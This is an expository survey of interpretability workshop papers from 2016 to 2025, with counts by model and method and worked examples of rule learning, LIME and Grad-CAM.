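# How the methods and models in interpretability workshop papers changed, 2016–2025

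## The workshops and how their papers are counted

Interpretability research tries to explain how machine-learning systems reach their outputs. A doctor may want to know which test results led a program to rate a patient as high-risk, and a developer may want to know which part of a chatbot produces a false answer. Between 2016 and 2025, the work at many of the field's meetings shifted from rules, scores for input features and heat maps over images to experiments on the internal workings of language models.

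Workshops offer one way to follow changes in interpretability methods and models, because they are small and most publish a list of accepted papers, which a reader can sort by kind of model and method. The sorting takes judgement, and gaps in the lists limit what any count can show.

### What a workshop paper is

A workshop is a meeting, usually one day long, held alongside a large research conference. This report covers workshops at ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, called NIPS until 2018) and EMNLP (Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing). Workshop papers are short, mostly four to nine pages, and a few reviewers decide which to accept. Most workshops are non-archival, meaning their papers do not count as formal publications, so a fuller version can still be submitted to a conference or journal.

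Workshops select papers quickly because the papers are short and the review is light. The first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, at ICML (2024), closed submissions on 29 May and met on 27 July, 59 days later. That autumn, the MINT workshop at NeurIPS gave each reviewer two or three four-page papers and two weeks to read them, according to its *call for papers* (2024).

Conference versions of workshop papers tend to appear much later. A benchmark for methods that explain deep networks is in the *Proceedings of the 2018 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2018) and reached the main NeurIPS conference in 2019. A paper on models that learn when to defer a decision is in the proceedings of a NIPS 2017 symposium, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), a year before its conference version. But workshop papers are not always this early. One paper at the ICML workshop,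 held in July 2018, was about networks that read electrocardiograms and had been public since May 2017. The organisers of the 2025 NeurIPS workshop welcomed papers already under review at NeurIPS itself (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Updates, *Submissions Open! Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at NeurIPS 2025*, 2025), so such papers have almost no lead over their conference versions.

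A workshop devoted to one approach, by contrast, needs a community before it can exist. The announcement of the ICML 2024 workshop, on the forum page *Would a tooling paper be appropriate for this workshop?* (2024), called the event a "lagging indicator" of the approach's academic legitimacy. A new method may therefore appear in a single paper at a general workshop years before it has a workshop of its own.

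### Tables, images and text

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers in it, its weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples, and after that they normally stay fixed. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input, so they differ from one input to the next. In a typical neural network, each layer takes a list of numbers *x* and computes

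*h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*),

where *W* and *b* hold weights, *h* holds the activations, and *f* is a simple function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. Take a single unit with weights 3 and −4 and with *b* equal to zero. The input (2, 1) gives 3·2 − 4·1 = 2, so the activation is 2. The input (1, 2) gives 3·1 − 4·2 = −5, so the activation is 0. The weights were the same both times. Large networks have billions of them, and reading them one by one tells a person very little.

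The kind of model a person can understand depends on the data. Tabular data come in rows and columns, for instance one patient per row, with columns for age and blood pressure. Each column already means something, so a person can understand a short model that uses the columns directly, such as a decision tree, which is a sequence of yes-or-no questions. An image is a grid of pixels, and a single pixel means almost nothing. Most image networks of the 2010s were convolutional, which means they slide small filters over the image and build larger patterns out of smaller ones.

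Models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model assigns a probability to each possible token at some position, usually the next one. Recurrent networks, the standard design for text in 2016, process one token at a time and keep a running summary of the text so far. The best-known kind is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM.

The transformer replaced them. Vaswani and colleagues introduced it in 2017, so neither of the 2016 lists could contain a paper on one. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions: position *i* computes a query vector *q*ᵢ, every position *j* it can look at supplies a key *k*ⱼ and a value *v*ⱼ, and position *i* receives the weighted sum

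Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ, with *a*ᵢⱼ proportional to exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ / √*d*).

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and the weights *a*ᵢⱼ add up to 1. Each position draws most from the positions whose keys match its query. Each layer has several of these units, called attention heads, working in parallel. The other part of the layer is a small feed-forward network, of the kind in the formula for *h*, which processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to the position's vector, and after the last layer the model converts the vector into token probabilities. Models that generate text use only earlier positions.

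### Readable models and explanations after training

*Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2018) groups interpretability methods by when they make a model interpretable. Intrinsic methods build interpretability into the model, while post hoc methods add a further step once the model exists. The paper divides post hoc methods into those that explain a whole model and those that explain one prediction.

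A model is interpretable by design if it is simple enough for a person to read directly, like a short rule list. Rich Caruana's talk at the NIPS 2016 workshop, whose abstract is in Nuit Blanche's *#NIPS2016* (2016), described a model his team used to predict pneumonia risk by adding up separate contributions from the patient's features. The model exposed surprising patterns in the data, of a kind that had kept more complex models out of use, and the team could remove those patterns because each feature's contribution was separate. A post hoc explanation is computed after a complex model has been trained and does not change the model. Such an explanation can be wrong about the model, which is why the organisers of the 2024 NeurIPS Interpretable AI Workshop argued for models that need no separate explanation.

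Authors use the terms "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) says that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa. Sorting papers by title alone can therefore misclassify them.

### The meetings and their lists

The oldest series is WHI, the ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning. Been Kim, Dmitry Malioutov and Kush Varshney edited the *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016), which includes papers on European Union law and on rules for reading breast scans. Adrian Weller joined them as an editor of the *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2017). NeurIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems* lists deep learning, rule-based models, symbolic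 regression and causality among the topics of the NIPS 2016 workshop.

BlackboxNLP, the yearly workshop on analysing and interpreting neural networks for language, began at EMNLP in 2018. Its full papers are archived in permanent proceedings, while its extended abstracts can still be published elsewhere. The contents pages of *The 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP* (2018) list 56 items, one more than the 55 talks and posters reported in its introduction.

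The 2024 ICML workshop took its name from mechanistic interpretability, research that explains a network through its internal components and computations. Two NeurIPS workshops followed on the same day in December 2024. The Interpretable AI Workshop covered both rule-based models for small tables and very large networks. The other, MINT, focused on controlling what a model generates by directly changing its activations or weights, as NeurIPS's *Foundation Model Interventions* describes.

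| Workshop | Place and date | Size of list |
|---|---|---|
| WHI 2016 | New York, 23 June 2016 | 24 papers |
| NIPS 2016 workshop | Barcelona, 9 December 2016 | 31 papers |
| WHI 2017 | Sydney, 10 August 2017 | 9 papers |
| NIPS 2017 symposium | Long Beach, 7 December 2017 | 25 papers |
| WHI 2018 | Stockholm, 14 July 2018 | 17 papers |
| BlackboxNLP 2018 | Brussels, 1 November 2018 | 33 full papers, 23 extended abstracts |
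| ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability | Vienna, 27 July 2024 | 93 papers |
| BlackboxNLP 2024 | Miami, 15 November 2024 | 35 full papers, 18 extended abstracts |
| NeurIPS 2024 Interpretable AI | Vancouver, 15 December 2024 | 30 entries |
| NeurIPS 2024 MINT | Vancouver, 15 December 2024 | 33 posters |
| BlackboxNLP 2025 | 2025 | 28 full papers, 4 shared-task papers, 26 abstracts |

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop met again at NeurIPS on 7 December 2025. ICML's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* says over 600 people attended the NeurIPS meeting but doesn't give the number of accepted papers, so the meeting has no row in the table.

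These workshops accept more papers than they reject. *The 7th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2024) reports that 53 of 91 submissions were accepted, or 58%, and the first BlackboxNLP accepted about 72%. The lists of accepted papers probably reflect what people chose to submit more than what reviewers preferred.

### Two labels for each paper

Each counted paper gets one main model type and one main method. The five model types are classical or tabular models, image networks, recurrent or other pre-transformer text networks, transformer language models, and "other or none".

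| Main method | What the paper mostly does |
|---|---|
| Interpretable by design | Builds a model that a person can read directly |
| Feature attribution | Scores how much each input feature contributed to one output; over the pixels of an image, the scores form a saliency map |
| Concept-based | Explains outputs through human-named concepts, such as "striped" |
| Probing | Trains a small classifier on activations to see what information they contain |
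| Intervention on internals | Changes something inside the network and measures the effect on the output |
| Sparse autoencoder | Trains a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary |
| User study, position paper or other | Anything else |

Intervention on internals includes activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another. It also includes most searches for a circuit, the subset of a network's components and connections that is said to carry out a particular behaviour.

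Grad-CAM, from the NIPS 2016 workshop, is easy to classify. Its abstract describes a technique for convolutional networks that produces a heat map of the image regions that mattered for a prediction. The technique uses gradients, which measure how much a class score changes when a value inside the network changes slightly. The paper's main model type is image network and its main method is feature attribution. Some of the networks in the paper caption images or answer questions about them, and the paper also evaluates whether the heat maps inspire trust in people, but these parts serve to test the heat maps and don't change the classification.

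Each paper is labelled by what it does, even if it uses a different name for the method or none. For example, another NIPS 2016 abstract describes classifiers that predict a tweet's length, hashtags and other properties from its vector. The paper is labelled as probing, although the abstract does not use that word.

Other papers don't fit neatly under one label. PrivacyScalpel, on BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* page for 2025, uses probes to find the layers of a language model that hold personal data and a sparse autoencoder to isolate the relevant features, then intervenes to suppress them. Such papers are labelled by the method that the abstract credits for the main result. PrivacyScalpel is counted under sparse autoencoders because its abstract attributes the advantage over older techniques to the sparse features. Another reader could defend the label "intervention on internals".

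Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen organised the first BlackboxNLP, and in *Analyzing and Interpreting* (2019) they sorted its approaches differently, into four groups: altering a network's input and watching its performance, decoding information from its representations, changing its architecture to make it more explainable, and testing it on simplified or formal languages. Decoding corresponds to probing in the seven-way scheme, but tests on formal languages have no label of their own there and mostly fall under "other". The seven-way scheme therefore hides a kind of work that mattered in 2018, because its labels were chosen to track later methods.

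### Limits of the counts

Some of the lists are so short that a single doubtful label can look like a trend. One paper changes a percentage by 11 points at WHI 2017, compared with about one point at the ICML 2024 workshop. Some lists include abstracts and others only titles, so each count is marked as based on abstracts or titles. Percentages are given only where the count covers every accepted paper.

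The early WHI and NIPS volumes are essentially indexes of papers posted to the preprint server arXiv, so an accepted paper that nobody posted would be missing. The one exception is an extended abstract in the 2018 proceedings. The 2016 WHI volume also lists one paper, on topic discovery, as presented at a different ICML workshop.

Some work appears at more than one workshop. A paper on linguistic minimal pairs is on both the BlackboxNLP and MINT lists for 2024, and a method that combines LSTMs with hidden Markov models, a simpler kind of sequence model, seems to have appeared at both 2016 meetings. Each workshop's count includes such papers, so the counts add up to more than the number of distinct papers.

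A harder problem is that the workshops had different organisers, who asked for different things. The call for papers for the 2024 workshop at ICML explicitly invited work on sparse autoencoders, so the share of such papers on its list is weak evidence of their share of the whole field. That workshop and WHI 2016 have no organiser in common. BlackboxNLP is the fairest comparison over time because it is the only series with lists near both ends of the period, but its organisers also changed completely between 2018 and 2024.

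For the same reason, a change from one workshop to another need not mean that anyone changed their mind. Suppose twenty people submit papers on rule lists in 2016, and in 2024 the same twenty do so again while eighty newcomers submit papers on language models. The share of rule lists drops from 100% to 20% even though nobody has switched methods. Caruana seems to have kept his earlier approach. Eight years after his pneumonia talk, he spoke at the Interpretable AI Workshop on "GlassBox" learning with tabular data. Kim's case is less clear. After helping to start WHI, she gave a keynote at NeurIPS's *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2025), but an invitation to speak is weak evidence about her own methods. Distinguishing researchers who switched methods from newcomers would require comparing the same authors' papers across the years, which counts of whole lists don't do.

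## Rules, trees and tabular data at the ICML workshops of 2016 and 2017

Of the 33 papers on the first two WHI lists, 19 mainly study classical or tabular models and one studies an image network. None has a saliency map as its main method, although histories of interpretability often begin with saliency maps on image classifiers.

### What the 33 papers studied

| Label | WHI 2016 (24 papers) | WHI 2017 (9 papers) |
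|---|---|---|
| Model: classical or tabular | 15 | 4 |
| Model: image network | 1 | 0 |
| Model: recurrent or other pre-transformer text network | 1 | 0 |
| Model: transformer language model | 0 | 0 |
| Model: other or none | 7 | 5 |
| Method: interpretable by design | 9 | 3 |
| Method: feature attribution | 3 | 2 |
| Method: concept-based, probing, intervention or sparse autoencoder | 0 | 0 |
| Method: user study, position paper or other | 12 | 4 |

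For 2016, 15 of the labels rest on abstracts or full papers and nine on titles. All nine labels for 2017 rest on titles.

The *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* include several kinds of readable models, among them a decision chain that sorts people by risk, models that score a clock-drawing test, linear models of brain activity and rules of musical composition. The proceedings also cover clustering. In *Clustering with a Reject Option*, Srivastava, Zou and colleagues (2016) let an analyst reject one grouping of the data and ask for another.

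The only paper clearly about an image network is *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2016), by Das, Agrawal and colleagues. They blurred images and had people sharpen the regions needed to answer a question. They then compared those regions with the attention maps of networks doing the same task. An attention map shows how much weight a network gives each part of the image, and the maps did not seem to match the regions people sharpened. A paper with a title about visualising reinforcement learning may involve a second image network, since such systems often learn from screen images.

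Text was slightly more common than images in the 2016 papers. Four have the preprint server's subject code for language and three have the code for computer vision, though one of those three is a general essay. Only one of the four text papers, *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models* (2016), by Krakovna and Doshi-Velez, is clearly about a neural network.

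Half of the 2016 papers fall under "other". Some clearly belong there, like the paper on European law, but four are close calls. Two of these reduce a large set of trees to a few rules, but the rules don't make the predictions, so the papers don't count as interpretable by design. *Explainable Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Collaborative Filtering* (Abdollahi and Nasraoui, 2016) limits a recommender to items it can explain, but nobody can read the underlying network directly. The fourth presents LIME, the best-known method at the workshop, but is under "other" because it is a position paper. Moving all four would give 12 papers that are interpretable by design and four on feature attribution, and would not change the image count.

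The organisers' tastes probably shaped these lists. Two of the three editors of the 2016 proceedings co-wrote the volume's paper on Boolean rules. The 2017 call, on ICML's *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* page, lists ten topics, including rule learning, additive models and clustering. Deep neural networks appear in the list once, in brackets, as one kind of black box. The papers in the *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* match the call fairly well. Even the paper with "feature attribution" in its title is about tree ensembles, to which it applies Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit.

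### Learning a short rule from a table

A two-level Boolean rule is a yes-or-no formula with one layer of ANDs and one layer of ORs. *Interpretable Two-Level Boolean Rule Learning for Classification* (2016) describes how to learn one from data. Every column must hold yes-or-no values, so Su, Wei and colleagues split each numerical column at ten thresholds. They also include the negation of every feature.

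In the AND-of-ORs form, each clause is a set of features joined by OR, and the rule predicts "yes" only if every clause is true. Learning a rule means choosing which features go into which clause. The method tries to minimise

(corrections needed) + *θ* × (features used).

The first term measures accuracy. It counts, for each row the rule gets wrong, the fewest features that would have to be added to or removed from the clauses to get that row right, ignoring all other rows. Su and colleagues call this the Hamming distance to an ideal rule. The second term measures length, adding *θ* for each feature in the rule.

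Take four invented patients and allow at most two clauses.

| Patient | Fever | Cough | Unvaccinated | Flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 4 | no | no | yes | no |

The rule "(fever OR cough) AND unvaccinated" classifies all four patients correctly with three features, so its cost is 3*θ*. The rule "unvaccinated" misclassifies only patient 4. One removal would fix that row, because an empty clause is false, so this rule's cost is 1 + *θ*. A rule with no features gives every patient the same answer and misclassifies two, so its cost is 2. The three-feature rule therefore has the lowest cost when *θ* is below 1/2, the one-feature rule when *θ* is between 1/2 and 1, and the rule with no features when *θ* is above 1.

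Counting corrections gives a finer measure than counting errors. If only one clause were allowed, the rule "fever OR cough" would misclassify patient 3, and fixing that would take two corrections because the patient has both symptoms and both features would have to be removed.

A person can check four rows by hand, but the number of possible rules explodes as columns are added. Even the one-clause problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Su and colleagues settle for good rules without a guarantee that they are the best. One of their two algorithms improves a single clause at a time:

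1. It holds the other clauses fixed and sets aside every "no" row that one of them already rejects, since one false clause is enough.
2. It relearns the remaining clause on the rows that are left. To make this step fast, it temporarily lets a feature be partly included.
3. It does this for each clause in turn, keeps the update that lowers the cost most, and starts again.

The other algorithm assigns each "no" row to the clause that can reject it most cheaply and then relearns all the clauses at once.

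Su and colleagues tested both algorithms on ten public datasets. The first ranked 3.1 on average for test error among eight methods, behind the decision-tree program C5.0 (2.6) and an older rule learner, RIPPER (2.8). Its advantage was shorter models. On a large set of telescope data, it used 11 features on average and had an error rate of 17.4%, while C5.0 used 367 features and had an error rate of 14.1%.

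On two datasets the method chose no features, like the rule favored above when *θ* is high. On one of them this constant answer had a lower error rate than C5.0 and RIPPER, and on the other it was about two points worse. Such a rule is as short as possible, but it gives the reader no information about how the cases differ. Length is only a stand-in for understanding, and a short rule that does use features can still be hard to understand. One learned rule detects Parkinson's disease from voice recordings using five conditions. Anyone could apply it, but few people could judge whether a "recurrence period density entropy" below 0.480 makes medical sense.

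### LIME: a simple model around one prediction

Rules of this kind need columns that are already meaningful. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one prediction at a time without changing the original model. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) used it to argue more broadly that the explanation should be separate from the model. A model-agnostic method only needs to feed inputs to a model and read the outputs, so it works with any kind of model.

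For an input *x*, LIME's explanation is

*ξ*(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*ₓ) + Ω(*g*).

Here *f* is the model and *G* is a family of simple models, usually linear ones. *L* measures how badly a simple model *g* imitates *f* near *x*, and *π*ₓ sets how much each nearby input counts. Ω is a penalty for complexity. The formula has the same form as the one for Boolean rules, an error plus a penalty for length. But the rule learner fits the true answers in the data, while LIME fits the model's outputs, even when they are wrong.

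The same authors give the details in their conference paper, *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). For a sentence, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Describe the sentence by which of its words are present, even if the model itself uses something less readable.
2. Make many altered copies by deleting random words, and run the model on each copy.
3. Weight each copy by exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is its distance from the original and *σ* sets how quickly the weight falls.
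4. Choose at most *K* words and fit a linear model to the outputs by weighted least squares. In the formula, Ω is zero up to *K* words and infinite beyond that.

Suppose a model rates the phrase "not bad" as positive with probability 0.9. Keeping or deleting each word gives only four possible copies of the phrase. Suppose also that a copy's weight halves with each deleted word.

| Words kept | Model's output | Weight | Linear fit |
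|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| not | 0.3 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| bad | 0.1 | 1/2 | 0.3 |
| neither | 0.4 | 1/4 | 0 |

The best linear model gives "not" a weight of 0.5 and "bad" a weight of 0.3. Its weighted squared error is 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.09. If *K* is 1, the best choice is "not" alone with a weight of 0.7, and the error rises to 0.165.

Someone reading the two-word explanation could easily conclude that "bad" is a positive word for this model, although the model gives "bad" alone a score of only 0.1. The model gives the pair a high score, which separate weights can't express. Ribeiro and colleagues found the same problem when they explained an LSTM's output for "This is not bad," where "not" and "bad" both received positive weights. By November 2016 they had published a variant that explains individual predictions with if-then rules, in *Nothing Else Matters*. Rules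 were therefore also useful as a format for explaining other models.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations are faithful by applying it to models that used at most ten features for any prediction, so they knew which features it should find. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. This is good evidence for small models, but it can't establish that the explanations are as faithful for a deep network, where nobody knows which features the model used.

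They also tested whether explanations help people by deliberately training a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The classifier's one glaring flaw was easy to show in a picture, so the result probably overstates how much LIME would help with subtler faults.

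### Four rules for a tree ensemble

A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many decision trees. It usually predicts better than one tree, but it divides the possible inputs into hundreds or thousands of regions, each with its own prediction. *Making Tree Ensembles Interpretable* (Hara and Hayashi, 2016) keeps the ensemble for making predictions and trains a second, much smaller model to describe it. The smaller model covers every input with a handful of conditions, as the Boolean rule does, but it resembles LIME in being trained afterward to imitate a model that stays in use.

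The method uses a number of regions fixed in advance, which was four in the tests. It treats both the ensemble and the small model as probability distributions over outputs and region patterns, and adjusts the small model to bring the two distributions close. To do this, it alternates between estimating how strongly each data point belongs to each region and updating the regions and their predictions to fit those estimates.

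On artificial data with a simple checkerboard pattern, the method reduced 744 regions to 4, and the error rose only from 0.01 to 0.02. It did much worse on real data about the heating needs of buildings. The four rules were sensible enough, with compactness as the main dividing line, but they lost most of the ensemble's accuracy, with an error of 20.19 against 0.22. Hara and Hayashi call this reasonable because a single decision tree did worse, at 168.19. That comparison looks unreliable, because the tree's printed rules split "relative compactness" at 624.75 while the four-rule model splits it at 0.75, which suggests that the columns were mixed up.

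### Readable models or explanations of any model

Ribeiro and colleagues make their case largely from text and images. They argue that a language has too many words for a short rule list or decision tree to judge the sentiment of sentences accurately. Many models take in lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, but a separate explanation can still use words. The explanation can also be tailored to its audience, since they cite one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently went through 29,050.

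*Interactive Semantic Featuring for Text Classification* (Jandot, Simard and colleagues, 2016), a paper at the same workshop, offers some evidence against the claim about text, although its task was classifying topic, not sentiment. It used a linear model with 27 features to pick out web pages about health. Each feature counted matches to a dictionary that a person had compiled. The model would rank a random health page above a random other page 95.1% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a model that used about 7,000 individual words. However, the dictionaries were "smoothed", meaning that a second model judged from the surrounding words whether, say, "may" was a month, so some of the complexity had moved from the classifier into its features. With plain dictionaries the figure was 86.4%.

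Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, makes a similar complaint about linear models, which often match deep networks only by using heavily engineered inputs. Lipton denies that rules, trees or linear models are inherently readable, since a long enough rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. For example, the linear models in *Explaining Classification Models Built on High-Dimensional Sparse Data* (2016), by Moeyersoms, d'Alessandro and colleagues, have thousands or even millions of features, so the paper offers methods for explaining them. I think Lipton is right, so the choice is between using small models and explaining large ones.

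Two years later, Rudin (2018) made the fullest case for small models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She points out that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it, and the original would be unnecessary. An explanation can also match the model's outputs while relying on different features. For example, if a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race, an explanation based on race could reproduce most of its predictions even though the model never uses race.

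Results from WHI 2016 support the worry about incompleteness. *A Model Explanation System* (Turner, 2016) explained single predictions of a credit model with simple conditions, such as having no checking account. For 99% of the test cases, the explanation involved either the applicant's credit history or their checking account status. These features were important, but a model restricted to them gave a different prediction from the original in 22.4% of the cases, so the explanations left out much of what decided individual applications.

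Defenders of LIME can reply that it is only meant to be accurate near one input, and that users can measure how closely it fits there. Ribeiro and colleagues also concede that a black box may be unacceptable where law or ethics requires an exact explanation. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, argued that the EU's new data protection law would in effect let people demand an explanation of automated decisions about them. Rudin doubts that the law requires such explanations to be accurate, but accepts that even a post hoc explanation would have revealed that one network for reading X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" printed on the images.

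Much of the disagreement is about how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth for tables with meaningful columns. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict rearrest from more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. A program called CORELS produced the list in less than a minute. It minimises the error rate plus a penalty for each rule, much as Su and colleagues do, but it can prove that no other list scores better.

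On other tabular data, simpler models performed worse. In *Building an Interpretable Recommender via Loss-Preserving Transformation*, Dhurandhar, Oh and Petrik (2016) wanted short rules for choosing which promotion to show a customer, because marketing managers distrusted recommendations they couldn't check. Keeping the rules few substantially lowered the expected purchase rate. In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025), a single tree explained 28% of the variation in household income in a survey, while an ensemble of 500 trees explained 55%.

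Rudin objects that comparisons like these hold the data fixed, whereas in practice analysts who can read a model find errors in the data and fix them. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from reprocessing the data after interpreting the results. Standard tree software also adds one split at a time, so it may miss a better short tree. These are fair points, but they don't guarantee that a readable model will close a gap as large as the one in the income data. The loss of accuracy seems to vary from table to table, and the only way to measure it is to build both models. Rudin proposed requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

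## Feature attribution and saliency maps at the NIPS meetings of 2016 and 2017

Four of the 31 papers at the NIPS workshop of December 2016 are mainly about image networks, as are eight of the 25 at the NIPS symposium a year later, compared with one of 33 at WHI. A short rule list can't replace a large image network, so papers on these networks mostly explain them after training, often with a map of the pixels that mattered.

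### What the 56 papers studied

| Label | WHI 2016 and 2017 (33 papers) | NIPS 2016 (31 papers) | NIPS 2017 (25 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: classical or tabular | 19 | 13 | 9 |
| Model: image network | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Model: recurrent or other pre-transformer text network | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Model: transformer language model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model: other or none | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| Method: interpretable by design | 12 | 9 | 6 |
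| Method: feature attribution | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Method: probing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Method: concept-based, intervention or sparse autoencoder | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Method: user study, position paper or other | 16 | 14 | 15 |

The NIPS 2016 labels are based on the abstracts that Nuit Blanche collected and the full text of six papers. The 2017 labels are based on the titles and subject codes in the symposium's proceedings, *Interpretable Machine Learning*.

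Classical and tabular models fall from 58% of the papers at WHI to 42% and then 36% at the NIPS meetings of 2016 and 2017, while image networks rise from 3% to 13% and then 32%. The 2016 count of image-network papers could rise from four to seven if it included three others that involve them to some degree: one tests its method on a small image network as well as on an older kind of classifier, one studies agents that play Atari games, and one presents a theory of network depth with experiments on image data. In 2017, seven of the eight image papers are listed under computer vision on the preprint server. The classification of the eighth, about stress in plants, is a guess from its title.

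The methods changed much less than the models. Feature attribution accounts for 15% of the papers at WHI, 23% at NIPS in 2016 and 16% in 2017, and papers on readable models outnumber it at every meeting. The 2017 figure is uncertain because two of the four titles mention only an aim to "visualise" something in a network. Attribution was also used on data other than images. *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient* (Hechtlinger, 2016) applied it to text networks, and another 2016 paper displayed LIME's scores on drawings of fuel molecules. Despite its small share of the papers, the 2016 organisers seem to have rated this work highly, since both papers listed in NeurIPS's *Best paper award talks* (2016) are about measuring the importance of features.

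Been Kim helped organise both WHI and the NIPS workshop in 2016, so a complete change of organisers can't explain the difference in models. How the meetings were described probably mattered more. NeurIPS's description of the NIPS workshop opens with deep networks and their success at recognising objects and modelling language, whereas WHI's 2017 call mentioned such networks once, in brackets. The symposium's call, reprinted on Andrew Gelman's blog as *Workshop on Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), listed deep learning first among its topics. It also invited opinions for and against interpretability, which may be why so many of the 2017 papers fall under "other". NIPS 2017 also had a separate workshop, NeurIPS's *Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning*, which these counts exclude and which may have drawn some image papers away from the symposium.

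### How Grad-CAM draws a heat map

Each convolutional layer of a neural network produces a stack of grids called channels. Each channel responds to some pattern, and each cell of its grid corresponds to a region of the image. An earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), added up the channels of the last convolutional layer, weighted by how strongly each one contributed to the network's output. These weights were directly available only in networks that averaged each channel and passed the averages straight to the output, so users had to rebuild and retrain other networks first.

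Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this restriction by computing the weights from gradients. Let *y* be the network's score for one class, such as "cat", and let *A*ᵏᵢⱼ be the activation of channel *k* at row *i* and column *j*. The weight of channel *k* is its average gradient over the *Z* cells of the grid:

*α*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ.

The heat map is the weighted sum of the channels with negative values set to zero, an operation called ReLU:

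*L* = ReLU(Σₖ *α*ₖ*A*ᵏ).

For networks that CAM can handle, these weights match CAM's, so the older method is a special case apart from the ReLU.

Here is an invented example with two channels on a 2×2 grid.

| Cell | Channel 1 | Its gradient | Channel 2 | Its gradient | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 2 | 0.4 | 2 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
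| Bottom left | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0.4 | 4 | −0.2 | −1 | 0 |

The gradients of channel 1 average (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4)/4 = 0.5, and those of channel 2 average −0.25. The top-right cell is therefore 0.5·2 − 0.25·2 = 0.5. The finished map is brightest at the top left, where channel 1 is strong.

The two cells in the bottom row look the same on the map, although they affect the "cat" score very differently. Nothing is active at the bottom left. At the bottom right, channel 2 is strongly active and lowers the "cat" score, perhaps because there is a dog there, but the ReLU sets this negative value to zero. Averaging the gradients also loses information, because channel 1's gradient is twice as large at the top left as elsewhere, but the map uses the same weight of 0.5 everywhere.

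Grad-CAM maps are coarse because their grid has far fewer cells than the image has pixels. Another method, Guided Backpropagation, shows fine detail such as fur and stripes, but for a photograph of a dog and a cat, its map is nearly the same whichever animal the user asks about. Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the two maps together to produce Guided Grad-CAM.

In a network that answers questions about pictures, the score *y* can belong to any possible answer instead of an object class. When one such network was asked about the colour of a fire hydrant with a yellow cap, the map for "red" covered the red lower part, the map for "yellow" covered the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant.

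Grad-CAM has lasted. *Interpretable breast cancer classification using CNNs on mammographic images* (2024) used the same two formulas on X-ray images eight years later.

### How well the maps did in tests

Selvaraju and colleagues compared Guided Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation in three ways.

| Test | Guided Backpropagation | Guided Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| People who named the right object | 44.44% | 61.23% |
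| Rating of the better network, from −2 to +2 | +1.00 | +1.27 |
| Rank correlation with occlusion | 0.168 | 0.261 |

The first test used photographs that contained exactly two labelled kinds of object, with a map drawn for one of them. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then chose which of the two objects the map depicted. Guessing would be right about half the time. The workers apparently learned nothing about the class from the older maps, and the new ones helped modestly.

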